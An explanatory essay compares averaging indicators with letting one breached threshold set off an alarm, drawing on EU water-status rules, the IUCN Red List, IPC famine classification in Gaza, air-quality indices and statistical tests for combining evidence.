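The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, sorts rivers, lakes and coastal waters into five classes of ecological status: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. In rivers, biologists assess plants and algae, invertebrates that live on the bottom, and fish. The worst of these results sets the class, a rule known as "one out, all out". A river rated high for plants and invertebrates but poor for fish is therefore classed as poor.

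The worst-indicator rule applies fully only to the biology, because only the biology can put a river in the poor or bad class. Failing a standard for nutrients or oxygen can lower a river no further than moderate. Damage to its physical form, such as its banks and flow, can by itself only lower it from high to good.

Each water body also has a separate chemical status, which it fails if any listed hazardous substance exceeds its limit. The European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that 37% of Europe's surface waters were in good or high ecological status and 29% in good chemical status. A few persistent substances, mainly mercury and some flame retardants, cause most of the chemical failures. Without them, about 80% of surface waters would pass.

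England, which kept the rule after leaving the EU, had an extreme case of this. In 2016, 97% of its surface waters were in good chemical status, and in 2019 none were. The Environment Agency had introduced new methods and standards for persistent chemicals, and all the waters failed on one group of flame retardants, though they had not suddenly become more polluted. Because every river had the same status, the results were of no use for deciding which to clean first.

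Governments and water companies complain mainly that the rule hides progress. Suppose new sewage works move a river's plants and invertebrates from poor to good, while a dam keeps the fish in poor status. The river is still classed as poor, so the spending appears in the official statistics to have achieved nothing. The rule also gives an authority a reason to neglect rivers with several problems if a cheaper project could move a different river into a higher class.

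Defenders of the rule reply that different groups of organisms respond to different kinds of damage. Nutrients tend to affect algae first, while dams stop migrating fish. Averaging the groups' results would allow a river that fish can't reach to be classed as good because its algae were healthy, even though the directive's aim is a functioning ecosystem. They also argue that governments should show progress by publishing the results for each group next to the overall class. EU law already allows governments to draw separate maps for the persistent chemicals.

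This reply works for the reporting problem, but anyone who makes it must accept that the overall class is a poor measure of change. Under the directive, the class is a legal test of whether a river has reached the required condition, and a strict rule makes more sense for that test than for measuring progress.

The same loss of information could have let authorities do further damage. In a river already in poor status because of its fish, the invertebrates could decline from good to moderate without changing the overall class. In 2015, in a case about deepening the river Weser in Germany for shipping, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a water body's status deteriorates as soon as any one element falls by a class, even if the overall class stays the same. If an element is already in the lowest class, any further decline in it counts. The worst element therefore still sets a river's overall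 class, but authorities have to check every element separately to decide whether a project has harmed the river.

### The five criteria of the Red List

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which classifies species by their risk of extinction. The three threatened categories are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. Each has five criteria, labelled A to E, and a species qualifies by meeting any one of them. These are the main thresholds for the lowest and highest of the three categories:

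| Criterion | Vulnerable | Critically Endangered |
|---|---|---|
| A. Decline over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | At least 30% | At least 80% |
| B. Small range, plus two of three further conditions | Under 20,000 km² in extent, or under 2,000 km² occupied | Under 100 km² in extent, or under 10 km² occupied |
| C. Small and declining population | Under 10,000 mature individuals | Under 250 mature individuals |
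| D. Very small population | Under 1,000 mature individuals | Under 50 mature individuals |
| E. Probability of extinction from a quantitative analysis | At least 10% in 100 years | At least 50% in ten years or three generations |

A species can also qualify as Vulnerable under criterion D if it is confined to a very small area or a few places where one event could threaten it.

The IUCN Red List nests some of these rules inside others. A species qualifies as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria, but some criteria combine several conditions. Criterion B requires a small range and at least two of the following: a severely fragmented range or very few locations, continuing decline, and extreme fluctuations. A small range alone doesn't qualify a species because many species have always lived on a single island and are doing well. Criterion C requires both a small population and a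 decline.

The "any one" rule suits a field with very patchy data. Assessors may know that a frog species lives in a single valley that loggers are clearing, but not how many frogs there are. They can list it under criterion B and leave the other criteria blank. An average of the five criteria would need some value for each blank, and a rule that required all five would leave most threatened species off the list.

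The rule can also list a species that nobody expects to disappear soon. The 1996 Red List classed the southern bluefin tuna as Critically Endangered and the Atlantic cod as Vulnerable because fishing had greatly reduced both. Fisheries scientists objected that very large numbers of fish remained, and that a managed fishery reduces a stock deliberately. When the IUCN revised the criteria in 2001, it kept the "any one" rule but raised the decline thresholds to 90% for Critically Endangered and 50% for Vulnerable where the causes are understood, reversible and have ended. This addressed the false alarms within the decline criterion, so meeting any one of the other four was still enough to list a species.

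### Famine and the dispute over Gaza

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, is a five-phase scale of hunger that UN agencies, governments and aid groups run together. To classify an area as in famine, the worst phase, analysts look for three things at once:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by their weight for height, or at least 15% by the circumference of their upper arm.
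- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease. For children under five, the figure is four in every 10,000.

Each of these can have another cause. For example, an epidemic can raise deaths where food is plentiful. Requiring all three makes it unlikely that the IPC will declare a famine where there isn't one, which matters because the word carries so much political weight. But deaths usually rise last, so a strict reading would delay the declaration until many people had died. To reduce this problem, the IPC calls for urgent action in phase 4, Emergency, well before famine. It can also classify "famine with reasonable evidence" when clear evidence shows that an area has passed two thresholds and analysts judge from the rest of the evidence that it has probably passed the third.

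In July 2025 the IPC issued an alert that the worst-case scenario of famine was unfolding in Gaza. On 22 August its Famine Review Committee, a panel of independent experts who check the most serious findings, concluded with reasonable evidence that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. It expected famine to spread to two more governorates by the end of September. It didn't classify North Gaza, where conditions seemed as bad or worse, because it had too little data.

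The committee had direct evidence on food and child malnutrition. The malnutrition threshold was 15% because health workers had measured children's arms. For deaths, the committee inferred that the area had probably passed the threshold.

Israel's government rejected the finding. Israeli officials said that the IPC had halved the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% to get the result it wanted, and had left out later screening data with lower rates. They also pointed to the number of deaths. In a population of a million, the mortality threshold is 200 deaths a day, but Gaza's health ministry had by then counted fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the entire war.

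The complaint about the halved threshold is weak. The 15% figure applies to a different measurement, and it was in the IPC's published guidance before the war. The argument about deaths is more serious, since the committee had no count that reached the threshold. It answered that the system for recording deaths had largely collapsed, and that a hospital's list of malnutrition deaths leaves out people who died at home, or of infections that a well-fed person would have survived. That is plausible, and the rules allow the inference, but the inference was the least direct part of the evidence.

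The argument about deaths mattered because the rule required all three thresholds to be met, so a critic could overturn the classification by casting doubt on any one of them. Under the Red List's rule, a critic would have to refute every criterion that the species met. Requiring indicators to agree protects against false alarms, but it also means that missing data can block a correct alarm, and wars and sieges disrupt data collection.

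After a ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, more food entered Gaza. In December the IPC reported that no part of the territory was in famine. It still classified all of Gaza as in Emergency and expected about 1.6 million people to face severe food shortages into April 2026. It warned that famine could return if fighting resumed and supplies stopped.

### What an override has to specify

The designer first has to decide which indicators can override the rest. British Columbia allows only PM2.5 to do so. According to the Government of Alberta's *Air Quality Health Index*, Alberta allows more pollutants to do so, including sulphur dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which the national formula omits. An override can therefore cover a danger that the average doesn't measure. The best candidates are indicators that can signal serious harm on their own, as PM2.5 can when there is smoke.

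The level is harder to choose when several indicators can each set the result, because crossing any of their thresholds should then be about equally serious. In the US air quality index, 100 usually corresponds to the legal short-term limit for each pollutant, which gives the pollutants a common reference point, but heat has no such limit. *A New Combined Air Quality and Heat Index in Relation to Mortality*, a study of Monterrey in Mexico, tests an "either/or" index that takes the higher of an air-quality value and a heat value. The researchers had to transform the heat readings before they could compare the two.

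Levels also change as standards change. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency lowered the annual limit for PM2.5 from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre and announced new breakpoints for the index to match (EPA, 2024). A day at 10 micrograms used to score 42, or "Good", and now scores 53, or "Moderate". The Trump administration later asked a federal court to strike down the 2024 rule, but the court upheld it in June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). The regulation's worked example still uses old breakpoints for ozone and arrives at an index of 206, where the current table gives 226. Both are "Very Unhealthy", so the mistake doesn't change the advice here, but it would near the edge of a band.

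The override can set the final result or only a minimum. BCCDC (2023), a fact sheet from British Columbia's public health agency, describes the provincial index as the higher of two values, so the override can raise the index but never lower it. By contrast, the Government of Canada says that during smoke events the index is calculated from PM2.5 alone. Taken literally, this rule sets the final result. If officials declared a smoke event on the smoggy city day in the table, the index would fall from 9 to 3, because PM2.5 was only 30 and ozone and nitrogen dioxide would no longer count. Taking the higher value would keep the index at 9.

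A breach can also trigger a message without changing the index. In Alberta, a pollutant above its provincial threshold can replace the index value with "High" or "Very High", according to the Government of Alberta. But if PM2.5 passes 31 micrograms, enough to make the air hazy, while the index is still low or moderate, the province keeps the rating and adds a message that people may notice a change in visibility and can carry on outdoors unless they have symptoms. For dashboard A, the equivalent would be to leave the index at 35 and tell somebody about the fifth reading.

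Finally, an override needs a rule for lifting it. In British Columbia it lapses as soon as an hour's PM2.5 falls far enough, which suits smoke that can clear in an afternoon. The Red List is deliberately slower. A species can move to a more threatened category immediately, but it can move down only after it has met none of the higher category's criteria for five years, unless the original listing was a mistake. The delay keeps a species near a threshold from switching categories with every survey, but it also leaves some recovered species in too high a category for a few years. A famine classification has no such waiting period, so Gaza's could end within four months, while most of its people were still short of food.

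## The case for letting one breached threshold raise the alarm

The five main arguments for an override depend on different facts about the indicators and the people who use the index, so an argument that works for one index may fail for another.

### Dilution

Suppose the builder of dashboard A adds five more indicators, all of which read 20. The mean falls from 35 to 27.5, although nothing has become safer. An average can therefore drop below the alarm line just because somebody added normal indicators. That shouldn't stop an alarm, and an override prevents it by raising the alarm whenever any one indicator breaches its critical threshold.

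If one indicator reads $x$ and the other $n-1$ read $q$, the mean is

$$q + \frac{x-q}{n}$$

If one indicator reads 95 and the rest read 20, the mean rises above 20 by 15 points on a dashboard of five indicators, 7.5 points on one of ten, and 3.75 points on one of twenty.

Engineers who build water-quality indices call it eclipsing when the overall index looks acceptable although one pollutant is not. Swamee and Tyagi (2000), in *Describing water quality with aggregate index*, call it unacceptable for an index to be insensitive to a single variable. *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices* (2007) describes a related fault, rigidity, in which the formula shifts the index when an agency adds a variable for a new concern, even though the water hasn't changed.

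Testing for more pollutants can hide a breach in a water quality index that the Canadian Council of Ministers of the Environment endorsed in 2001. Users choose how many pollutants or other properties of the water to include, with a minimum of four, according to *A comprehensive review of water quality indices for lotic and lentic ecosystems* (2023). The index starts at 100 and loses points for the share of pollutants that break their guidelines, the share of tests that do so, and the size of the excess. Suppose one pollutant in a river is 10% over its limit in every test and the rest always pass. If an agency tests four pollutants equally often, both shares are 25% and the river scores below 80. If it tests twenty, both shares are 5% and the river scores above 95, which counts as "excellent".

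Defenders of averaging can object that normal readings are sometimes good evidence that the high one is wrong. If a bedside monitor shows a dangerously fast pulse but a nurse counts a normal pulse by hand, there is less reason to worry, and the index should fall.

Whether a normal reading on an added indicator should lower the index depends on whether that reading is less likely when the danger is real. If a reading of 95 on the first indicator means a 50% chance of real danger, and the second stays normal in 20% of real cases and 90% of false ones, a normal reading on the second cuts the chance to about 18%. If the second indicator stays normal in 90% of cases either way, the chance remains 50%. Averaging lowers the index by the same amount in both cases. A normal reading should therefore lower the index when the added indicator checks for the same danger, but not when it measures something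 else, as normal rainfall is no evidence that a report of fighting is false.

### Several routes to the same disaster

The second argument is about how the harm comes about.

1. Each indicator tracks a separate route to disaster.
2. Any one route is enough to cause it.
3. Therefore the total risk is at least as high as the risk from the worst route, however safe the others are.
4. If the risk from one route is more than people will tolerate, that alone is reason to raise the alarm.

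If the routes are independent, disaster is avoided only when every route fails to produce it, so the total risk is

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

With four routes at 1% each and one at 30%, this gives $1 - 0.99^4 \times 0.70$, or about 33%. The average of the five risks is 6.8%.

The result doesn't depend much on whether the risks are independent. If the four small risks occurred only when the large one did, the total would be 30%, and if no two risks occurred together, it would be 34%. Engineers face the same issue with fault trees, diagrams of how a system can fail. In PTC's *Application Example for FTA Calculation Methods*, a software manual, any of three sets of faults, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 6%, can cause a system to fail. The formula that assumes independence gives a 19.6% probability of failure, while the exact answer is 18.6%.

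The contrast between 33% and 6.8% supports an override less than it seems to, because five routes at 6.8% each have the same average and a total risk of about 30%, almost as high. Concentrating the risk in one route raises the total only slightly, since the total depends mainly on the sum of the risks. If the critical threshold for each route were 30%, a rule based only on single breaches would also miss five routes at 10% each, whose total risk is 41%. The calculation therefore supports an alarm based on total risk, which can be set off by one high-risk route or by several moderate ones together.

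It also requires probabilities, which most dashboards don't have. If a reading of 20 means a 1% risk and a reading of 95 means 30%, dashboard A's total risk is the 33% given above. Dashboard B's total risk is 14% if a reading of 62 means a 3% risk, but 41% if it means 10%. Without knowing how readings translate into risks, nobody can tell which dashboard shows the greater risk.

A deeper objection to averaging is that it suits indicators that are symptoms of one cause, as they often are, but can fail when each indicator is a separate cause of harm. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) contrasts melancholia with life stress. Low mood, tiredness and poor sleep all reflect melancholia, so they tend to rise together, and adding them up works well because random errors tend to cancel out. Losing a job, getting divorced and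 losing a relative are distinct sources of stress, and someone can suffer badly from just one of them. An average can hide that one high score behind several low ones, which Avila and colleagues call a cancellation effect.

If dashboard A's five indicators all reflect the same underlying problem, the formula for separate routes counts the same danger five times. A high reading on only one indicator would also be suspect, since the other four should have risen too.

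The builder can deal with this by first grouping the indicators by cause. Symptoms of the same cause go into a single estimate, for which an average may be suitable, and each separate cause then counts as a route. Avila and colleagues recommend a milder approach for distinct sources, which is to weight the scores. Weights can keep an important indicator from counting too little, but in a linear index low readings can still cancel a high one.

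Experts can disagree about whether the routes are separate. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala argues that advanced AI can go wrong in several ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. By contrast, Joseph Carlsmith models the risk from power-seeking AI as several conditions that must all hold, according to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. When every condition is necessary, the risk can't exceed the probability of the least likely one.

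The two kinds of model can both be right about different parts of a problem. A fault tree lists the smallest sets of events that cause failure whenever every event in any one set occurs. An indicator is a strong candidate for an override if the event it tracks is enough to cause failure on its own. If a fire needs both a gas leak and a spark, a high gas reading alone doesn't mean a fire is likely, but it may well justify an alarm because sparks are so hard to rule out.

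### Harm that rises steeply past a limit

In an average, a rise from 85 to 95 counts as much as a rise from 20 to 30. If harm grows much faster near the top of the scale, and better readings on other indicators don't reduce it, the average understates the danger of a single extreme reading. An alarm that responds directly to that reading would correct the error.

Which dashboard is worse depends on how steeply harm rises with each indicator. Suppose the harms from the indicators add up. If the harm from each indicator doubles with every ten-point rise, dashboard A is about twice as bad as dashboard B, even though four of A's five indicators are low. If it doubles every fifteen points, the two are roughly level, and if it doubles only every twenty, B is worse.

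Ecological economists make a related argument about what they call critical natural capital, the parts of the environment that do things people need and that nothing else can replace. The ozone layer is an example, since no amount of extra income would stop ultraviolet light from reaching crops. Ekins, Simon and colleagues (2003), in *A framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital*, start with what a part of nature does, ask how important that function is to people and other life, and derive a standard for maintaining it. Özkaynak, Devine and Rigby, in *Operationalising Strong Sustainability*, want to measure critical natural capital in physical units against physical thresholds, not in money.

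The economist Robert Solow defended the opposing view, that sustainability doesn't require us to preserve any particular thing because replacements can keep people as well off as before. The dispute is partly factual, because it depends on whether a replacement exists. Where none does, a composite index that lets gains elsewhere offset the loss will be misleading. *Strong sustainability and the environmental dimension of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024) argues that the UN's development goals are not enough to monitor environmental sustainability, and calls for additional measures of the natural capital that nothing can replace.

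The best-known set of environmental limits is the planetary boundaries framework, which 29 scholars proposed in 2009. It names nine processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use, and sets limits that together define a "safe operating space for humanity". Each process has its own limit, so progress on the ozone layer doesn't make up for breaching the climate limit.

Critics reply that damage increases gradually across many of these limits. The Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries*, a review by an American environmental think tank, finds no global tipping point for six of the processes, including land use, fresh water and nitrogen, and concludes that their boundaries are arbitrary. Loosening such a boundary would increase the damage, but not suddenly. In an article with Bradshaw, the ecologist Barry Brook accepts that local tipping points are real but argues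 that global change is gradual. Montoya and colleagues (2018) add that there is no evidence for planetary boundaries on biodiversity and that the idea is too vague to be useful to people who manage biodiversity.

When the critique by Montoya and colleagues appeared online, the framework's researchers replied in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017). They wrote that they had never claimed a global tipping point for biodiversity and that they assume most of the nine processes don't have one. Even where the evidence supports a tipping point, they don't place the boundary at it.

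This corrects a misreading, but it is also a concession that many boundaries are judgements about how much risk to accept. The argument for an override can still hold, because it depends on how steep the curve is. The doubling curve above has no tipping point, but it still makes dashboard A worse than dashboard B.

The case for one fixed line is weaker, though, when harm rises smoothly. If harm doubles every ten points, a reading of 91 is only about 15% worse than a reading of 89, yet only the higher reading triggers an override set at 90. A power mean, or an alarm with several levels, would follow the harm more closely. A fixed line is simple, and it is easiest to defend when there is a sudden change just beyond it.

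### Losses that gains elsewhere can't offset

Some supporters of an override appeal to values as well as to how harm works. If a town's chemical plant raises wages but poisons some of the children, an index that averages the two effects would let a large enough gain in wages cancel the poisoning. Many people would reject this.

1. No gain elsewhere makes up for certain harms.
2. An average lets a large enough gain elsewhere offset a rise in any indicator.
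3. Therefore an index shouldn't average an indicator of such a harm with the others, and a breach of its critical threshold should raise the alarm by itself.

Munda gives a less extreme case, a linear index of sustainability in which clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water. Munda argues more broadly that a common unit makes sense only when there is a single aim. Calories are a good unit for choosing food if the only aim is to eat less, but not if the food should also be cheap and tasty. An override avoids some of this difficulty, because each indicator can have a limit in its own units.

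But Munda argues against putting everything on one scale, and an override is only one way to avoid that. Munda prefers pairwise comparisons, which rank dashboard B as more dangerous than dashboard A. Having several separate aims justifies an override only if we also accept that a particular harm takes priority over the others.

If that priority is absolute, it has extreme consequences. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 million dollars and lowers the chance of one death by one in a million. That is 10 trillion dollars for each death it can be expected to prevent. An absolute priority on preventing this kind of death would still require the spending, even though the money could do far more good elsewhere. It is also unclear how to apply the priority when the same harm is possible whatever people do, as when a flood threatens a hospital and moving the patients could kill some of them.

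Supporters can answer that an override is much weaker than absolute priority. The indicator counts only through the average until it crosses the critical threshold, when the rule raises an alarm but leaves people to decide how much to spend. The hospital's alarm might lead people to carefully compare staying with leaving.

This is a good defence of the override, but it requires dropping part of the first premise. Setting the threshold at 90 instead of 70 means accepting more risk of the harm in return for fewer alarms. Small risks can also accumulate without a breach. If a regulator tolerates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year at each plant, a hundred independent plants have nearly a 10% chance of at least one disaster a year, even if none exceeds its limit. The more defensible claim is that some harms deserve far more weight than they get in an average, and that the people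 responsible should set that weight openly.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

An alarm can be expensive or embarrassing for the people who run an index and for those whose work it measures, so they have a reason to decide that a reading isn't serious. An average makes this easier because they can improve other indicators or revisit the many choices behind the formula. If experts have published a critical threshold beforehand, a breach is harder to explain away and improvements elsewhere can't cancel it, so the alarm is more likely to go off when it should.

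A dashboard with four readings of 55 and one of 95 has a mean of 63, which is above an alarm line of 60. If managers lower each of the four smaller readings by four points, the mean falls to 59.8 and the alarm stops, even though the most dangerous reading is still 95. An override at 90 would keep the alarm on until they lowered that reading too.

People can also dispute the choices behind a composite index. In tests Munda reports on the 2005 Environmental Sustainability Index, estimating missing data instead of leaving it out moved countries by ten places on average. Changing the aggregation rule moved them by eight, and replacing equal weights with experts' weights moved them by five. Without the estimates, Syria, Algeria, Belgium and the Dominican Republic would have ranked between 29 and 37 places higher. These methods are all respectable, so a government that dislikes its result may be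 able to find a better one honestly. An agency can use a cruder tactic on the Canadian water index, raising a river's score by adding pollutant tests that it expects the river to pass.

A single threshold leaves less to dispute than an average, even one whose indicators, weights and alarm line are all fixed in writing in advance. Outsiders can also see a breach without recalculating anything.

People may manipulate the indicator that can trigger the alarm on its own. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Managers might keep the fifth indicator at 89, move the sensor to a cleaner spot, choose an easier test, or put off measuring until after an important decision. They might also lobby for a higher threshold or neglect the other four indicators, which an average would give them some reason to attend to.

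Supporters can reply that manipulation is easier to catch when it is concentrated in one measurement, because an auditor has only that measurement to check. A long run of readings just below 90 looks suspicious. The rule can also require anyone who changes the threshold to publish the reasons before the next reading.

These safeguards depend on someone independent being able to take or check the measurement. Otherwise, outsiders may trust a published threshold more than they should, because the people with a reason to avoid the alarm also produce the number that triggers it. Applying the override to several indicators rather than one reduces the temptation to neglect the others, but each added indicator is another measurement to audit.

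### What each argument needs

| Argument | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | The other indicators measure different dangers, so their normal readings say little about the high one | The others would usually rise too if the danger were real |
| Separate routes | The event this indicator tracks can cause the disaster alone, and its risk is too high to tolerate | The disaster also needs a condition that is known to be absent |
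| Steep harm | Harm grows much faster near the threshold than lower down, and better readings elsewhere don't reduce it | Harm grows at a steady rate, or a replacement is available |
| Losses that can't be offset | The threshold marks a serious chance of a harm that the affected people would refuse to trade | They knowingly accept similar risks for similar gains |
| Accountability | Somebody has a reason to avoid the alarm, and somebody independent can check the measurement | The people with that reason control both the measurement and the threshold |

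All five arguments also depend on the reading being reasonably accurate. If dashboard A's fifth sensor is stuck at 95, an override will raise the alarm at every check.

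## The case for averaging: noise, false alarms and many weak signs

Every reading contains some error, and a sensor stuck at 95 is an extreme case. Averaging reduces the effect of these errors because errors in different indicators partly cancel out. It also avoids the extra false alarms that come with each additional threshold, and it can detect a danger that raises many indicators but none by much.

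### Errors that cancel out

Suppose each of $n$ indicators has an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The variances add up to $n\sigma^2$ for the sum. The average divides the sum by $n$, which divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The standard deviation of the error therefore falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If each reading on a five-indicator dashboard has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in the average has a standard deviation of about 4.5.

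However, averaging makes a rise in only one indicator harder to detect, because it shrinks that rise more than it shrinks the noise. If the fifth indicator alone rises by 30 points, that is three standard deviations of its own error, but the average rises by only 6 points, or about 1.3 standard deviations of the average's error. A rise shared by all five indicators becomes much easier to detect. If each rises by 30 points, the average also rises by 30, which is 6.7 standard deviations.

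An index can also reduce noise without mixing indicators. Measuring the fifth indicator five times and averaging the results also cuts the error to 4.5 points, and it preserves the full 30-point rise. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes something similar in intensive care, where a reading has to stay outside its limits for a few seconds before the bedside monitor sounds an alarm.

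Repeating a measurement removes only errors that change from one reading to the next, so it doesn't correct a stuck sensor. It is also impractical for an indicator such as a national survey that takes months. In those cases, the other indicators may be the only check on a suspicious reading, if they respond to the same danger.

### How false alarms multiply

Suppose ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of crossing their thresholds at any check when nothing is wrong. The chance that none crosses is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so an override that any one of them can trigger would give a false alarm at about 40% of those checks. With twenty indicators, the rate would be about 64%.

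To hold the total at 5%, each indicator needs a false-alarm rate $q$ such that

$$1-(1-q)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1-0.95^{1/10} \approx 0.51\%$$

Dividing 5% by ten, known as the Bonferroni correction, gives nearly the same answer. It works even if the indicators are not independent, because the chance that at least one of ten things happens can't exceed the sum of their ten chances. Lin (2025) gives this proof in *STATS 300C*, notes on a Stanford course by Emmanuel Candès.

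If readings follow a normal distribution, this correction moves each threshold from 1.64 to 2.57 standard deviations above the indicator's usual level. With a hundred indicators, the threshold would be 3.28. It rises slowly as indicators are added because extreme readings quickly become rare in a normal distribution. If large errors are more common than this distribution implies, as they are with faulty sensors, a higher threshold removes fewer false alarms.

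Supporters of an override can fairly reply that the 40% figure comes from adding indicators without adjusting their thresholds. But raising the thresholds makes real dangers easier to miss. A danger that raises one indicator by two standard deviations would push it past the old threshold 64% of the time, but past the new one only 29% of the time. If experts set the critical threshold at the level where harm begins, raising it to reduce false alarms also means that some harmful readings won't trigger an alarm, just because the dashboard has more indicators.

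### Adding up evidence

Several moderate signs can be stronger evidence than one extreme sign. The usual measure of a sign's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a reading is when the danger is present than when it is absent. A ratio of 3 is moderate evidence of danger, a ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety.

If the indicators are independent both when the danger is present and when it is absent, their ratios multiply. The odds of danger after the readings are

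$$\text{odds before} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each indicator adds its own amount of evidence to a total. Here are three sets of five readings, for a danger that had a 1% chance before anybody looked at them:

| | Likelihood ratios | Product | Sum of logs (base 10) | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five moderate signs | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 243 | 2.4 | 71% |
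| One strong sign | 30, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 12 | 1.1 | 11% |
| One extreme sign | 1,000, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 410 | 2.6 | 81% |

Together, the five moderate signs easily outweigh the strong one, although none of their ratios would cause much concern alone. This is the best argument for raising an alarm on dashboard B, where all five indicators read 62. But a ratio of 1,000 outweighs everything else in the sum, because there is no limit to the evidence one indicator can add. When readings are averaged instead, the top of the scale limits how far one indicator can move the result.

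In practice, errors limit how much one reading can count. If the fifth sensor sticks at 95 during 1% of quiet checks, a reading of 95 is at most 100 times as likely in danger as in quiet, even if real danger always produces it. Multiplying by the four ratios of 0.8 gives at most 41, which puts the chance of danger at no more than 29%. A builder who wants one reading to count as overwhelming evidence has to show that it almost never occurs by mistake.

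### The sum against the maximum

A fair comparison between averaging and an override requires both to have the same false-alarm rate. For example, an index might have ten independent, normally distributed indicators, each measured in standard deviations above its usual level. One detector averages the ten readings, and the other uses only the highest. Each detector's threshold is set so that it gives a false alarm in 5% of the checks made when there is nothing to warn about.

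In quiet times the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16, so its alarm line is $1.645 \times 3.16 = 5.20$. The alarm line for the maximum is 2.57, as calculated above.

Now suppose a danger raises all ten indicators by 0.8. The sum is then 8 on average, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the chance that it passes its line:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{8-5.20}{3.16}\right) = \Phi(0.885) \approx 81\%$$

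Each indicator stays below the maximum's threshold of 2.57 with probability $\Phi(2.57-0.8) \approx 0.9615$. All ten stay below it with probability $0.9615^{10}$, or about 68%, so the maximum detects the danger only about 32% of the time.

Suppose instead that the danger raises one indicator by 4 and leaves the other nine alone. The sum is 4 on average and passes its line with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{4-5.20}{3.16}\right) = \Phi(-0.380) \approx 35\%$$

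The affected indicator stays below 2.57 about 7.6% of the time, and the other nine all stay below it about 95.5% of the time. The maximum misses the danger only if both happen, so it detects the danger $1 - 0.076 \times 0.955$, or about 93%, of the time.

| What the danger does | Sum detects | Maximum detects |
|---|---|---|
| Raises all ten indicators by 0.8 | 81% | 32% |
| Raises three indicators by 2 | 60% | 65% |
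| Raises one indicator by 4 | 35% | 93% |

The two detectors perform about equally in the middle row. For shifts of this size, the sum loses its advantage once the danger is concentrated in about three of the ten indicators.

The same calculation applies to the two example dashboards if we assume that each indicator usually reads 40, with a standard deviation of 20. An average as high as dashboard B's 62 would then occur in about 0.7% of quiet checks, and at least one of the five indicators would read 95 or more, as on dashboard A, in about 1.5%. A 5% test on the average would therefore flag dashboard B but miss A, while a 5% test on the maximum would flag A but miss B.

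### Few strong signs or many weak ones

Statisticians have studied this choice since the 1930s as the problem of combining tests. Each indicator gives a p-value, the chance of a reading at least as high when nothing is wrong. L. H. C. Tippett's method looks only at the smallest p-value, so it is the maximum detector in another form. Ronald Fisher's method adds up the logarithms:

$$F = -2(\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n)$$

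Fisher's method resembles a plain sum of the readings, but it gives more weight to the smallest p-value. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017) show in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* that the plain sum, known as Stouffer's method, is the most powerful test when a danger shifts every normally distributed indicator by the same amount.

Suppose one of the ten indicators reads 4 and the other nine read 0. The plain sum is 4, below its alarm line of 5.20. In Fisher's method, the reading of 4 has a p-value of about 0.00003 and adds 20.7 to $F$, while each reading of 0 adds about 1.4. The total of 33.2 exceeds 31.4, the 5% alarm line for ten independent tests, so Fisher's method raises the alarm. Even so, *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) found Fisher's method the weakest of the methods it compared when the departure was concentrated in few places, and competitive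 when it was spread out.

No method is best in every case. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy cite Birnbaum's 1954 proof that any method that always treats smaller p-values as stronger evidence is best against some kind of danger. Choosing an aggregation rule therefore means guessing how the danger will show up in the indicators.

They are sceptical of Tippett's method, which they find "very difficult to justify in practice". It is exactly optimal only under odd conditions, in which the unaffected indicators somehow never produce a more extreme reading than the affected one. But a rule can be useful without being exactly optimal. Lin sets out the case in which one unknown indicator among $n$ shifts by $\mu$. The best test then averages the likelihood ratios for each possible culprit:

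$$L = \frac{1}{n}\left(e^{\mu x_1 - \mu^2/2} + e^{\mu x_2 - \mu^2/2} + \dots + e^{\mu x_n - \mu^2/2}\right)$$

Because the exponential grows so fast, the highest reading accounts for nearly all of $L$. When $n$ is very large, no test can do noticeably better in this case than a test based on the maximum.

The formula also makes it possible to see how the same readings can be strong evidence of one danger and useless as evidence of another:

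| | Likelihood ratio if danger raises all ten by 0.8 | Likelihood ratio if danger raises one by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten indicators read 1.5 | 6,634 | 0.14 |
| One reads 4, nine read 0 | 1 | 298 |

One reading of 4 among nine zeros is no evidence of a danger that raises every indicator slightly. If a builder thinks a danger could raise either one indicator sharply or all of them slightly, an average that misses the single reading of 4 discards strong evidence, and so does an override that misses ten readings of 1.5.

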